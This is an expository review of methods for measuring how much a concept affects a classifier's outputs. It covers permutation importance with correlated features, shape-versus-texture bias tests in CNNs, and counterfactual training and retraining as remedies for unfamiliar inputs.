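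Larger models pretrained on a great deal of text can also perform alike on standard test data but differently on other inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The resulting models all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test, but their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

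### Colour, shape and other visual concepts

Retraining a model from a new random initialisation does not always change its output on concept combinations missing from the training data. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained classifiers on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation each had three values and always agreed, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. They then tested the classifiers on all the combinations. In all three architectures, colour determined the output almost completely, with little variation over ten random initialisations.

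For two of the architectures, the output matched the shape label only a third of the time. A pure colour rule would give the same rate, because colour and shape agree in a third of all combinations. The effect of colour was therefore close to 1 and the effect of shape close to 0 across runs, although the training data would have allowed the reverse. With photos of faces, the result was less extreme. The classifiers relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single concept explained all their correct answers on the familiar combinations.

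Scimeca and colleagues argue that rules based on simple concepts take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find one. If they are right, the seed should matter most when the competing rules are about equally simple for the network. That might explain the difference from the bracket experiment, though neither experiment tests it directly. An effect that is stable across ten networks may reflect only their shared preference for colour, and would not show that the person who labelled the images had colour in mind.

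When a task requires several concepts, networks may fail on unseen combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested concepts with three values each, where the training data included two of the three combinations for each value. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent on familiar combinations, but it was still 60 to 80 per cent lower on unseen ones after training data of the same kinds was increased fourfold. Adding more varied concept values helped.

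How developers label the data can matter as much as the images. In *Complexity Induction*, a preprint on toy images, Abramov (2026) trained a network to assign one of twelve labels, such as "red-circle", to pictures of coloured shapes. He left two combinations out of training, and with ordinary labels the network did not identify either correctly in any run. He then used mixed labels, which for a picture of a red circle also assign some weight to other labels containing "red" or "circle", including labels with no pictures in the training data. Over 80 runs, accuracy on the missing combinations ranged from below 10 to above 90 per cent. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a narrower range, 68.8 to 100 per cent, for an image generator over three seeds.

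Accuracy also depended on which combination was missing. It averaged 70.8 per cent on red circles when they were missing, but 0.2 per cent on blue triangles when they were missing. Abramov also took networks trained with ordinary labels and retrained only the final layer with mixed labels. Accuracy on missing red circles rose from zero to 70.7 per cent. The networks had already partly separated colour from shape, so their complete failure on the missing combinations was a poor guide to what they had learned about either concept.

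### Correlated features with known coefficients

In most datasets, concepts are correlated, but not perfectly. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied this case with models whose input is a short list of numbers, called features. A common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its values among the examples and record how much the model's error grows. A partial dependence plot instead sets the feature to the same value in every example and averages the predictions. Since the features make up the whole input, no generator is needed, and the difference between two points on the plot is the CaCE of the feature.

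Both methods create combinations that don't occur in the data. Suppose a medical dataset contains 500 men and 500 women, and 50 of the women are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces, on average, 25 pregnant women and 25 pregnant men. Using the example of pregnant men, Hooker and Mentch point out that the measured importance of pregnancy then depends as much on predictions for these men as on predictions for pregnant women.

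For their main simulation, they generated data from a known formula:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\epsilon$$

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. All the features are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$. A Gaussian copula gives these two a chosen correlation without changing their individual distributions. The simulation fits a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units to 2,000 observations, and averages the results over 50 repetitions.

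With a correlation of zero, all three models ranked the features correctly, including the tie between $x_1$ and $x_5$ and those in between. With a correlation parameter of 0.9, the random forest and the neural network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient. They often even ranked them above $x_9$, whose coefficient is larger. The linear model's ranking did not change. Hooker and Mentch prove why: for a linear model with fitted coefficient $\hat\beta_j$, the expected importance is

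$$2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$$

This formula does not involve the correlation. It gives about 0.167 per observation for a coefficient of 1 and 0.24 for a coefficient of 1.2.

In a second version, they reduced the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, leaving the pair still ranked too high.

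A smaller simulation shows how an irrelevant feature comes to look important. The outcome is $x_1$ plus noise. A second feature, $x_2$, has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. A decision tree divides the feature space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training examples in each box. A random forest averages many trees and usually restricts each split to a random selection of features, so the trees often split on $x_2$ in place of $x_1$. This does little harm to predictions on examples like the training data, because the two features are nearly equal there.

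Now take an example with $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=0.1$, and suppose that shuffling changes $x_2$ to 0.9. No training example is nearby, but every tree still has to put the new point in a box. One tree might use a box containing everything with $x_1$ below 0.2, where the average outcome is about 0.1. Another might use a box containing everything with $x_2$ above 0.8. The training examples in that box mostly have a high $x_1$ too, so the tree predicts about 0.9. If half the trees follow each pattern, the forest's prediction rises from about 0.1 to 0.5 because of a feature that has no effect on the outcome. (The numbers are invented, but the forests that Hooker and Mentch trained behave in this way.)

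In the main simulation, both correlated features affect the outcome, and a second mechanism contributes. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together, a split on either one captures much of the effect of both, so the forest splits on them more often, which strengthens its response to them.

Neural networks fail in a different way. Across 100 networks trained on the smaller problem, predictions agreed well near the data but varied much more away from it. Shuffling a feature moves many examples into the region where predictions vary, which makes the feature appear more important. Hooker and Mentch suspect a cause similar to what makes a high-degree polynomial swing widely beyond the points it was fitted to.

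The simulation compares the importance scores with the formula that generated the data, and by this standard the forest's scores are misleading. But if the forest's prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when $x_2$ changes, 0.4 is the correct individual effect of $x_2$ on the forest. Similarly, an effect of 0 for nesting accurately describes a network that only counts brackets, even if its developers wanted it to check the nesting. The simulation is good evidence that flexible models misrepresent the data-generating process where they had no training data, but not that querying them there misrepresents the models. Whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the process is a separate question.

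### Permutations that stay close to the data

If the trouble comes from shuffling that separates features that belong together, one remedy is to restrict the shuffling, and another is to retrain the model without the feature. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, take the first approach and propose three methods:

1. Convert each feature to a normal distribution according to the ranks of its values. Predict the feature of interest from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back and reverse the conversion.
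2. Make the same conversion, but replace the feature with a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same statistical relation to the other features as the original.
3. Divide the feature's range into short intervals and move each example only to the two ends of its own interval. One index then summarises the squared changes in the prediction, and another summarises the squared slopes.

They prove that the first two methods produce examples with the same distribution as the original data if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features. In an illustration with two features whose correlation was 0.95, shuffling the prediction errors without the conversion still placed some points outside the range of the data.

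Borgonovo and colleagues then repeated the simulation with ten features. This is a favourable test because the data come from a Gaussian copula. They set the correct importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 0.033 each when the correlation is 0.9, and at 0.167 when the features are independent. Under ordinary shuffling, the estimates for the linear model and the neural network stayed close to 0.167, and those for the random forest were higher. With the first two restricted methods, the estimates for the linear model and the neural network were close to 0.033, while those for the random forest varied more.

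Most of this fivefold reduction comes from a change in what the score measures, not from correcting extrapolation error. The restricted score measures how much $x_1$ matters once $x_2$ is known, and it is lower because $x_1$ varies little when $x_2$ is fixed. The linear model had the right form and explained 99 per cent of the variance in new data, so it extrapolates well, and a coefficient of 1 implies an importance of 0.167. Only the random forest's excess over 0.167 is an error by the standard of Hooker and Mentch. They had found a similar excess for neural networks, but it did not reappear here. The two teams trained their networks with different software, which may be enough to explain the difference.

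The results for the third method also depend on the standard used to judge them. The index based on squared changes ranked the features incorrectly. The index based on squared slopes rated the two correlated features the same as the three independent features that also have a coefficient of 1, which agrees with the coefficients but not with the benchmark of 0.033.

Extrapolation caused much larger errors on real data. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise feature interactions to the Boston Housing dataset, which has 506 records of house values and 13 features. Shuffling the residential zoning feature increased the mean squared error by about 220, whereas always predicting the average house value would give a total error of only 84. The first restricted method reduced this increase to 0.72, while knockoffs reduced it only to 54. These two results differ by a factor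 of 75, and neither can be checked because the true effect is unknown.

The same regression also produced absurd predictions when used with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features by replacing some of their values with values from other examples. For a house worth 8.8, in a dataset with an average of 22.5, one of the predictions used in the calculation was −1,000. Linear models didn't have this problem in the simulation because the true formula was a simple sum, but a regression that multiplies features together can give extreme predictions for unusual combinations. The random forest was the least affected on the housing data. Its predictions are averages of training outcomes, so they can't fall outside the range of those outcomes.

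Restricting the shuffling also hides some effects completely. In the two-rule example, $B$ determines $A$, so a shuffle that respects the relation between them changes nothing. Both concepts get an importance of 0 whichever rule the classifier follows, even though together they determine every output. Suppose all the women in a hiring model's training data attended women's colleges and none of the men did. A restricted shuffle would give gender an importance of 0 even if the model relied on nothing else. To tell whether the model uses gender or college, someone has to score an application of a kind missing from its training data, such as one from a woman who attended a different type of college.

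## Images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another

In photos, a cat almost always has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a network's correct labels do not show which cue it uses. Finding out requires an image in which the cues conflict, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Researchers have used these cue-conflict images more than any other missing combination to measure a concept's influence, and they still disagree about the results.

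Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the image set that most later work uses in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 categories. Many researchers believed that CNNs recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

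Geirhos and colleagues first tested the networks on black silhouettes and line drawings, which contain shape but little texture. The networks recognised far fewer of them than people did. However, the networks had not been trained on drawings, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images that looked more like photos but combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

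### Making the images

They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image in the style of another. For a cat with elephant skin it works roughly as follows:

1. Feed a photo of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin to a network that has already learned from ImageNet.
2. For the cat, record the activations in a deep layer, which preserve where things are in the image.
3. For the skin, record how strongly each pair of features $i$ and $j$ occurs together, $G_{ij}=\sum_p F_{ip}F_{jp}$, where $F_{ip}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $p$. Summing over positions discards the location.
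4. Adjust the pixels of a new image until its activations resemble the cat's and its sums resemble the skin's.

Geirhos and colleagues used 160 photos of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photos of textures, from 16 categories such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. All four networks in the study classified every one of these photos correctly. For man-made objects, the "texture" was often a photo of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture, or 1,280 in total, and excluded from the results the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

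Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The shape bias of a person or a network is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape}+\text{answers matching the texture}}$$

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture of the image, the share that matched the shape was 95.9 per cent for people, 42.9 for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. ResNet-50's top three labels for a cat with elephant skin were Indian elephant, indri (a lemur) and black swan.

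### Answers that match neither cue

The shape bias leaves out every image for which the answer matched neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that their ResNet-50 chose the shape category for 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture category for 48.4 per cent. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7/60.1, or 19.5 per cent, which excludes the other 39.9 per cent of the images.

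As a result, the score can rise even if the network responds no more strongly to shape. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained to name objects with one trained to detect how far a photo was rotated. They then retrained the final layer of both to name objects.

| Original task | Matches shape | Matches texture | Matches neither | Shape bias | Effect of shape | Effect of texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
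| Naming objects | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Detecting rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The paper does not report the two effects, but they can be calculated from its figures. Each is a CaCE in which the score is 1 if the network gives a particular answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a researcher takes an image of a car with elephant skin and changes the car's outline to a cat's. The probability of the answer "cat" rises from its level when neither shape nor texture suggests a cat to its level when the shape does. Let $s$ be the share of answers that match the shape and $n$ the share that match neither shape nor texture. The average effect over all categories is $s-n/14$, because the answers that match neither are spread over 14 other categories.

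The network that learned to detect rotation has a shape bias 10 points higher, even though shape affects its answers slightly less. Its shape bias is higher because texture affects its answers much less. For most of the images where its answer no longer matches the texture, the answer doesn't match the shape either.

### How training changes the score

Hermann and colleagues tested whether the preference for texture comes from the architecture or the data. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so these architectures can learn shape.

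Hermann and colleagues then changed how photos are prepared for training on ImageNet. Developers usually crop each photo at random, sometimes keeping only 8 per cent of its area. A crop that small may show a cat's fur but not its outline. Using central crops raised the shape bias in all four architectures tested, for example from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent in ResNet-50. In a separate series of experiments, they kept random crops and added further changes one after another.

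| Changes to ResNet-50's training, each added to those above | Matches shape | Matches texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the photo | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent distortion and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

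In this series the network did become more responsive to shape, since the share of its answers that matched the object's shape more than tripled. Colour distortion, blur and noise nearly doubled the shape bias and reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points. Geirhos and colleagues had already raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81 per cent by training it on photos repainted in the styles of random paintings.

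### Does style transfer change only the texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the conflict images and the experiment with people. One is that the transferred texture also carries colour and pieces of shape. For example, parts of chairs are still visible in one image of a boat with the texture of chairs, as expected if the texture comes from a photo of many chairs.

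In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether texture images also contain shape information. Across categories, networks' accuracy on textures correlated with their accuracy on silhouettes and outlines. This may be because the textures contain shape information, or because some categories are easier to recognise in any form.

Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer applies texture to the background as well as the object, which gives the texture more space than the shape. In an earlier control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. This result fits the objection, although Geirhos and colleagues considered these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly distinct in them.

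The third objection concerns the human participants, who answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. In another control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten participants to ignore the shape and choose the texture, but the participants still mostly chose the shape. However, Hermann and colleagues calculate that these participants identified the texture category only 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent by chance. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both categories in conflict images, and these people identified 78 per cent of the shapes but only 42 per cent of the textures. People cannot choose a texture they do not recognise, so the 95.9 per cent figure probably overstates how strongly they prefer shape when both cues are clear.

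For the networks, the bias may be in the opposite direction, toward texture. Hermann and colleagues point out that style transfer relies on the features of a CNN trained on ImageNet, so the images are not independent of the networks being tested. The algorithm may reproduce exactly the aspects of a texture that such networks detect best.

The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. The networks have 1,000 labels, which the test reduces to 16 categories. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network's top three labels are rabbit, cat and dog, and the test records "cat" if rabbit is not a permitted answer. Averaged over a range of CNNs, the top answer from the full list matched the shape in 4 per cent of conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent. With the restricted list, it matched the shape in 20 per cent and the texture in 30 per cent. These averages correspond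 to a shape bias of 16 per cent with the full list and 40 per cent with the restricted one.

### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose to weaken one feature in an ordinary photo and measure how much accuracy the network loses. They selected 50 photos from each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and altered each one in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photo into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
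- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photo to greyscale.

Twenty people and 12 networks classified the resulting images. This time people chose from a list of words instead of icons and could answer "not clear". The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and five of the networks kept. ViT is a vision transformer, an architecture that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. CLIP uses the same architecture but was trained on images paired with text.

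| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

All 12 networks lost the most accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. They counted a network's answer as correct only if its probability exceeded 0.5. Accepting the most probable answer instead raised the basic ResNet-50's figure for local shape from 28 to 36 per cent but did not change the ranking.

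Texture mattered more in a harder test with all 1,000 ImageNet categories. ResNet-50 kept an average of 62 per cent of its accuracy after smoothing and 24 per cent after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88 per cent of the categories. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy from smoothing than networks trained on everyday photos, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like textures from above.

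But the two alterations may not be equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. A network that relied equally on shape and texture would therefore probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

### Matching the strength of the alterations

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this difference. They argue that an accuracy loss depends both on how much a network relies on a feature and on how much useful information the alteration destroys. Measures of edges and fine detail do not capture the second factor. For instance, moving a photo five pixels to the side greatly reduces the shape scores but leaves the object just as recognisable.

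Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) measures how much harder an alteration makes it to tell the categories apart:

1. Describe each of 800 unaltered photos with wavelets, a standard mathematical description of detail at different scales, with no neural network involved.
2. Find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Calculate $J$, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them.
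4. Alter the photos, describe them with the same combinations of numbers and calculate $J$ again.

$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

If $J$ falls from 2.0 to 1.2, for example, the SDI is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues applied varying amounts of Gaussian blur to alter texture and smooth warping to alter shape. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. They conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' result.

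It is unclear how much of this reversal comes from the matching. Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations, using warping instead of shuffling and Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter. In a pilot test that did not match the two by SDI, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, and the average accuracy retained was 68 per cent under blur and 72 per cent under warping. Gaussian blur also damages shape. In the pilot test, it reduced one of the study's two shape measures to 57 per cent of its original value, so some of the loss under blur may reflect reliance on shape.

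Another weakness of the index is that Jiang and colleagues use the same 800 photos to choose the combinations that best separate the categories and to calculate the original $J$. Because they allow up to 512 components, part of the separation is probably specific to these photos. The SDI could then rise because a photo has changed, even if its category is still easy to recognise, which is the fault they find in the older measures. They report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability, but those measures would have the same problem if they use the same components.

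Their experiment shows that the ranking of shape and texture depends on how the images are altered. Neither study is enough to establish whether CNNs depend more on shape or on texture.

### Showing one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues also isolate cues, but without using conflict images or damaged photos. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 categories. For ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, they extract the object's outlines and draw them in white on black. For the other ten, which have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and honeycomb, they cut patches from inside the object and rearrange them. People identified 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures.

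The score depends on where the correct label ranks in the network's full list of labels. If it ranks $r$th, the image scores $1/r$, so second place gives 0.5 and hundredth place gives 0.01. The average over the shape images is the sensitivity to shape, and the average over the texture images is the sensitivity to texture. Kim and colleagues report both numbers because a ratio alone can hide large differences. For example, a network that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent.

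The researchers tested the REFINED-BIAS benchmark on 32 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. They expected four kinds of training to increase the preference for shape and a fifth, adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist imperceptible changes to an image, to have no effect. REFINED-BIAS gave the expected result in all five cases. On the original conflict images, two of the four showed no significant change, including the kind designed to promote shape recognition, while adversarial training increased the preference for shape more than the shape-focused methods did. Burgert and colleagues' test did not show the expected increase for models trained to recognise shape either.

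This evidence is weaker than evidence from a benchmark with a known effect, because Kim and colleagues set the expectations themselves. Adversarial training might in fact make networks respond more to shape, in which case the results from the conflict images would be correct and those from REFINED-BIAS wrong.

The design also prevents a direct comparison between the shape and texture of the same object. A network might recognise hourglasses by outline and strawberries by surface, and score highly on both, but those scores would not show which cue it uses for cats. Kim and colleagues chose categories in which one cue is distinctive, and report that adding less distinctive categories makes the results mixed and statistically insignificant. The texture preference of 0.49 that they found for a standard ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images, therefore applies to an unusual selection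 of objects.

### Distance from the training data

Altered photos do not combine a cat with an elephant, but they are still not ordinary photos. Shuffling a photo of a dog in a 6 × 6 grid produces 36 displaced squares with straight seams between them. Burgert and colleagues report a perfect texture-preservation score of 1.000 for shuffling, but they cap the score at 1, so it cannot reflect the extra detail that the seams add. They acknowledge that such artefacts may affect a network independently of the feature they meant to remove.

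They also acknowledge that some networks may have been trained on similarly altered images. This makes the comparison between the two versions of ResNet-50 hard to interpret. The version with modern training kept 62 per cent of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle, compared with 28 per cent for the basic version. It may depend less on local shape, or it may have done better because many modern training methods include images that have been cut up and mixed.

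Jiang and colleagues chose warping because it leaves no seams. But their SDI matches alterations by how much category information remains, not by how unfamiliar the images are, so a blurred photo and a warped photo with the same SDI may lie at very different distances from the training data. Since people take blurred photos, unfamiliarity probably accounts for more of the loss under warping than under blur. If so, correcting for it would strengthen their conclusion about texture.

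Kim and colleagues address the problem by choosing recognisable categories and checking that networks can classify them. When choosing from the full list of labels, CNNs identified 46 per cent of the shape images and 63 per cent of the texture images, compared with 4 and 21 per cent for conflict images. The networks' answers are therefore less likely to be arbitrary. But a distinctive hourglass may be easy to recognise in an unfamiliar style, and white outlines on a black background resemble the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues considered too far from photos.

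None of these studies directly measures distance to the training data, so they give no firm basis for assuming that altered photos are generally closer to it than conflict images. The strength of the alteration probably affects this distance more than the type of test does, since a photo of a cat is still ordinary after slight blurring but not after being cut into 36 pieces.

### Which cue wins and which cue is needed

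Even with perfect images, a conflict test and a suppression test would measure different things. A conflict test measures what Jiang and colleagues call cue preference, or which cue determines the answer when shape and texture disagree. A suppression test measures what they call feature reliance, or how much the recognition of ordinary images depends on each cue.

The two can differ, for example, in a hypothetical network that gives each label 2 points for a matching shape and 3 points for a matching texture. The network chooses the label with the most points if its total reaches a threshold.

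| Points needed | Cat's shape, elephant's texture | Cat without texture | Cat without shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Elephant" | "Cat" | "Cat" |
| 2.5 | "Elephant" | No match | "Cat" |
| 4 | No match | No match | No match |

If a label needs only 1 point, the network follows texture whenever the two cues conflict, so its shape bias is zero, but it still recognises every cat without its texture. If a label needs 4 points, the network depends completely on both cues, and the conflict test excludes all its answers.

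The two results for ResNet-50 are therefore compatible. It classifies by texture in roughly four fifths of the conflict images that it assigns to one of the two categories, and it also keeps 80 per cent of its accuracy when smoothing weakens the texture of ordinary photos. Hermann and colleagues give further evidence that the network retains information about the cue that does not determine its answer. A simple classifier that used the activations of a late layer of ResNet-50 identified the shape in 66 per cent of conflict images.

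In CaCE terms, the two tests compare different values of the same concept. The conflict test replaces cat fur with elephant skin, and the suppression test replaces it with smoother cat fur, so the two effects can differ widely even if both are measured correctly. Burgert and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that CNNs can often still recognize objects when texture is reduced, but it does not refute the claim that CNNs usually follow texture when it contradicts shape.

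Defenders of the conflict test can also point out that suppression may miss a concept's influence altogether. When a label needs only 1 point, removing either cue alone changes nothing, so suppression would suggest that neither matters, even though the two together determine every answer. Removing both would show that the network needs at least one of them, but not which has more weight. Finding that out requires an image in which the cues disagree. Such an image can be an ordinary photograph, for example of a knitted elephant or a car painted with zebra stripes.

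Shape bias also helps somewhat to predict a model's behaviour on other images. When Hermann and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 62.2 per cent, its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent, even though its accuracy on ImageNet photos fell. The two measures did not rise in proportion, however. The first change, colour distortion, produced most of the gain on sketches, raising accuracy to 28.1 per cent, but raised shape bias by only 6 points. Colour distortion may have helped with sketches for reasons unrelated to shape.

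## Experiments that make counterfactual inputs familiar to the model

If a classifier's answers to unfamiliar inputs are arbitrary, researchers can train it on such inputs, but the extra training may also change the effect they wanted to measure. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on repainted photos, conflict images presumably became less strange to the network, but its shape bias also rose sharply. Because the network had learned to rely on shape, its higher score doesn't show which cue the original network would have followed if conflict images had been familiar to it, and that question may not have an answer.

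### Training on partly deleted texts

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, made an early case for this kind of training. They study explanations that pick out the words in a text that matter most to a classifier. They judge an explanation by how much the classifier's confidence in its original label drops when only the chosen words remain (sufficiency, where lower is better) and when the chosen words are removed (comprehensiveness, where higher is better). Both measures require the classifier to score texts with missing words, which ordinary training data do not contain.

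Their argument uses a simple example. Suppose BERT learns to label single words from a dictionary as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask symbol and compares the model's scores before and after. The second score is always the score for a lone mask, which the training data doesn't determine. If the model happens to give a lone mask a 0.9 probability of being positive, "awful" will seem very important and "delightful" hardly important, while a probability of 0.1 would reverse this.

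Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but the score also depends on the random seed and on the model's prior, meaning its tendencies before training. They do not claim that the score is wrong about the model. They write that the cause of the drop in confidence is unambiguous for a single trained model, and that a model trained on the altered texts would be a different model.

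Counterfactual Training makes incomplete texts familiar to the model by adding a partial copy of each text to its training batch. The copy keeps the original label and a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. On texts with randomly deleted words, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between several ways of deleting a word, such as masking it or cutting it out, which supports the view that those differences came from the model's unfamiliarity with such texts.

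Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered texts are to the model. The proxy is imperfect because a model trained to predict labels from fragments will predict them more accurately even if its scores don't better reflect how it uses each word.

The explanation scores often became worse. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for their best method, which searches through many possible sets of words.

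| Dataset | Sufficiency, standard training | Sufficiency, Counterfactual Training | Comprehensiveness, standard training | Comprehensiveness, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| FEVER | −2.0 | −3.7 | 37.7 | 24.1 |

Hase and colleagues argue that the better scores of standard models are no reason to prefer them, because words whose removal sends the confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the resulting text is unfamiliar to the model. This is plausible, but the models in the two columns may also use words differently, and the scores can't separate the two explanations.

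Counterfactual Training also gives the importance score a new meaning. A random deletion contains no information about the missing words, so the best a model can do with a fragment is to predict the probability of each label given the words that remain. If training is successful, the drop in confidence is approximately

$$\Pr(y\mid \text{all the words})-\Pr(y\mid \text{the remaining words})$$

In the dictionary example, training on masked words with their original labels would move the score for a lone mask to the share of positive words in the dictionary. That share depends on the data rather than the seed, as Hase and colleagues intended, although they say they cannot guarantee that training fully removes the seed's influence. But a word's importance score would then measure how much the word adds to what the rest of the text reveals about the label.

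### Removing a concept and training again

Another approach is to train one model with a concept and a second model without it, and compare their errors. Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining because importance scores computed without it were misleading in their simulations. A variant scrambles the concept's values before the second training run, which makes the concept useless but keeps the number of inputs the same. Both models then make predictions only on familiar combinations.

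For a linear regression, Hooker and Mentch show that dropping feature $j$ increases the squared error by about

$$\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i \delta_{ij}^2$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\delta_{ij}$ is the part of its value in example $i$ that the other features cannot predict. If another feature is an exact duplicate, every $\delta_{ij}$ is zero and the feature appears worthless, however large its coefficient.

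The same happens in the two-rule example, where $A$ and $B$ always agree and either one determines the label.

| Concepts available during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 100% |
| $A$ only | 100% |
| $B$ only | 100% |
| Neither | 50% |

Removing either concept does not reduce performance, so both appear unimportant. Yet if the original model follows the rule "output $A$", switching $A$ changes every output. Relearning measures how much information a concept adds to the others, which depends on the dataset and the training method. It does not measure how one fixed model uses the concept.

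Hooker and Mentch call the reduced scores of correlated features a compensation effect. The most reliable check they know of is to remove features in pairs and retrain, which would reveal the 50-point loss here. Twenty concepts make 190 pairs to test. In their bicycle rental data, temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but low when they retrained the model after shuffling, presumably because features such as the season carry much of the same information.

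Relearning can help a developer decide whether to collect applicants' gender at all. But it could badly mislead an auditor of the earlier hiring model. Gender and college always went together in that model's training data, so a model retrained without gender would be just as accurate, even if the original model relied on gender.

Counterfactual Training has this problem too. If a model that follows the rule "output $A$" is trained further on examples with $A$ masked and $B$ visible, it will learn to use $B$ whenever $A$ is missing. Masking $A$ then leaves the output unchanged, so the training that makes the masked input familiar also reduces the measured importance of $A$ to zero.

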